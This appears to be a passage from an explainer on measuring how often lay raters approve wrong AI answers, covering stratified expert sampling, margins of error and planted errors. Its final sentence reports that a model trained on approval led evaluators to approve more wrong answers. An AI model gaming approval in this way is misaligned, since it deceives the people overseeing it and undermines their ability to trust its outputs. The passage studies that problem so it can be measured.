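Suppose that lay raters approve 9,000 of 10,000 answers and reject 1,000, and experts check 200 from each group. The experts find 31 wrong answers among the approved ones (15.5%) and 120 among the rejected ones (60%). Applying these percentages to the full groups gives an estimated 1,395 wrong answers approved and 600 rejected, so the false approval rate (the share of wrong answers that lay raters approved) is about 70%. Pooling the two samples would give 31 out of 151, or 21%, because rejected answers make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the total.

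Estimating the false approval rate takes a larger sample when the model is good, because fewer of its answers are wrong. If experts check 400 answers at random and 80 are wrong, an estimated rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If only 20 are wrong, the margin is about 20 points, and the experts would have to check about 1,600 answers to halve it. Planting errors requires less checking by experts, but raters may find planted errors easier or harder to spot than the model's own.

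The experts should give their verdicts before seeing the lay ones, since confirmation bias may affect experts too. More than one expert should judge any error that isn't clear-cut. The developer also needs a separate estimate for each model and subject, and a new one whenever the model or the raters change. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, while Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model had been trained on approval.
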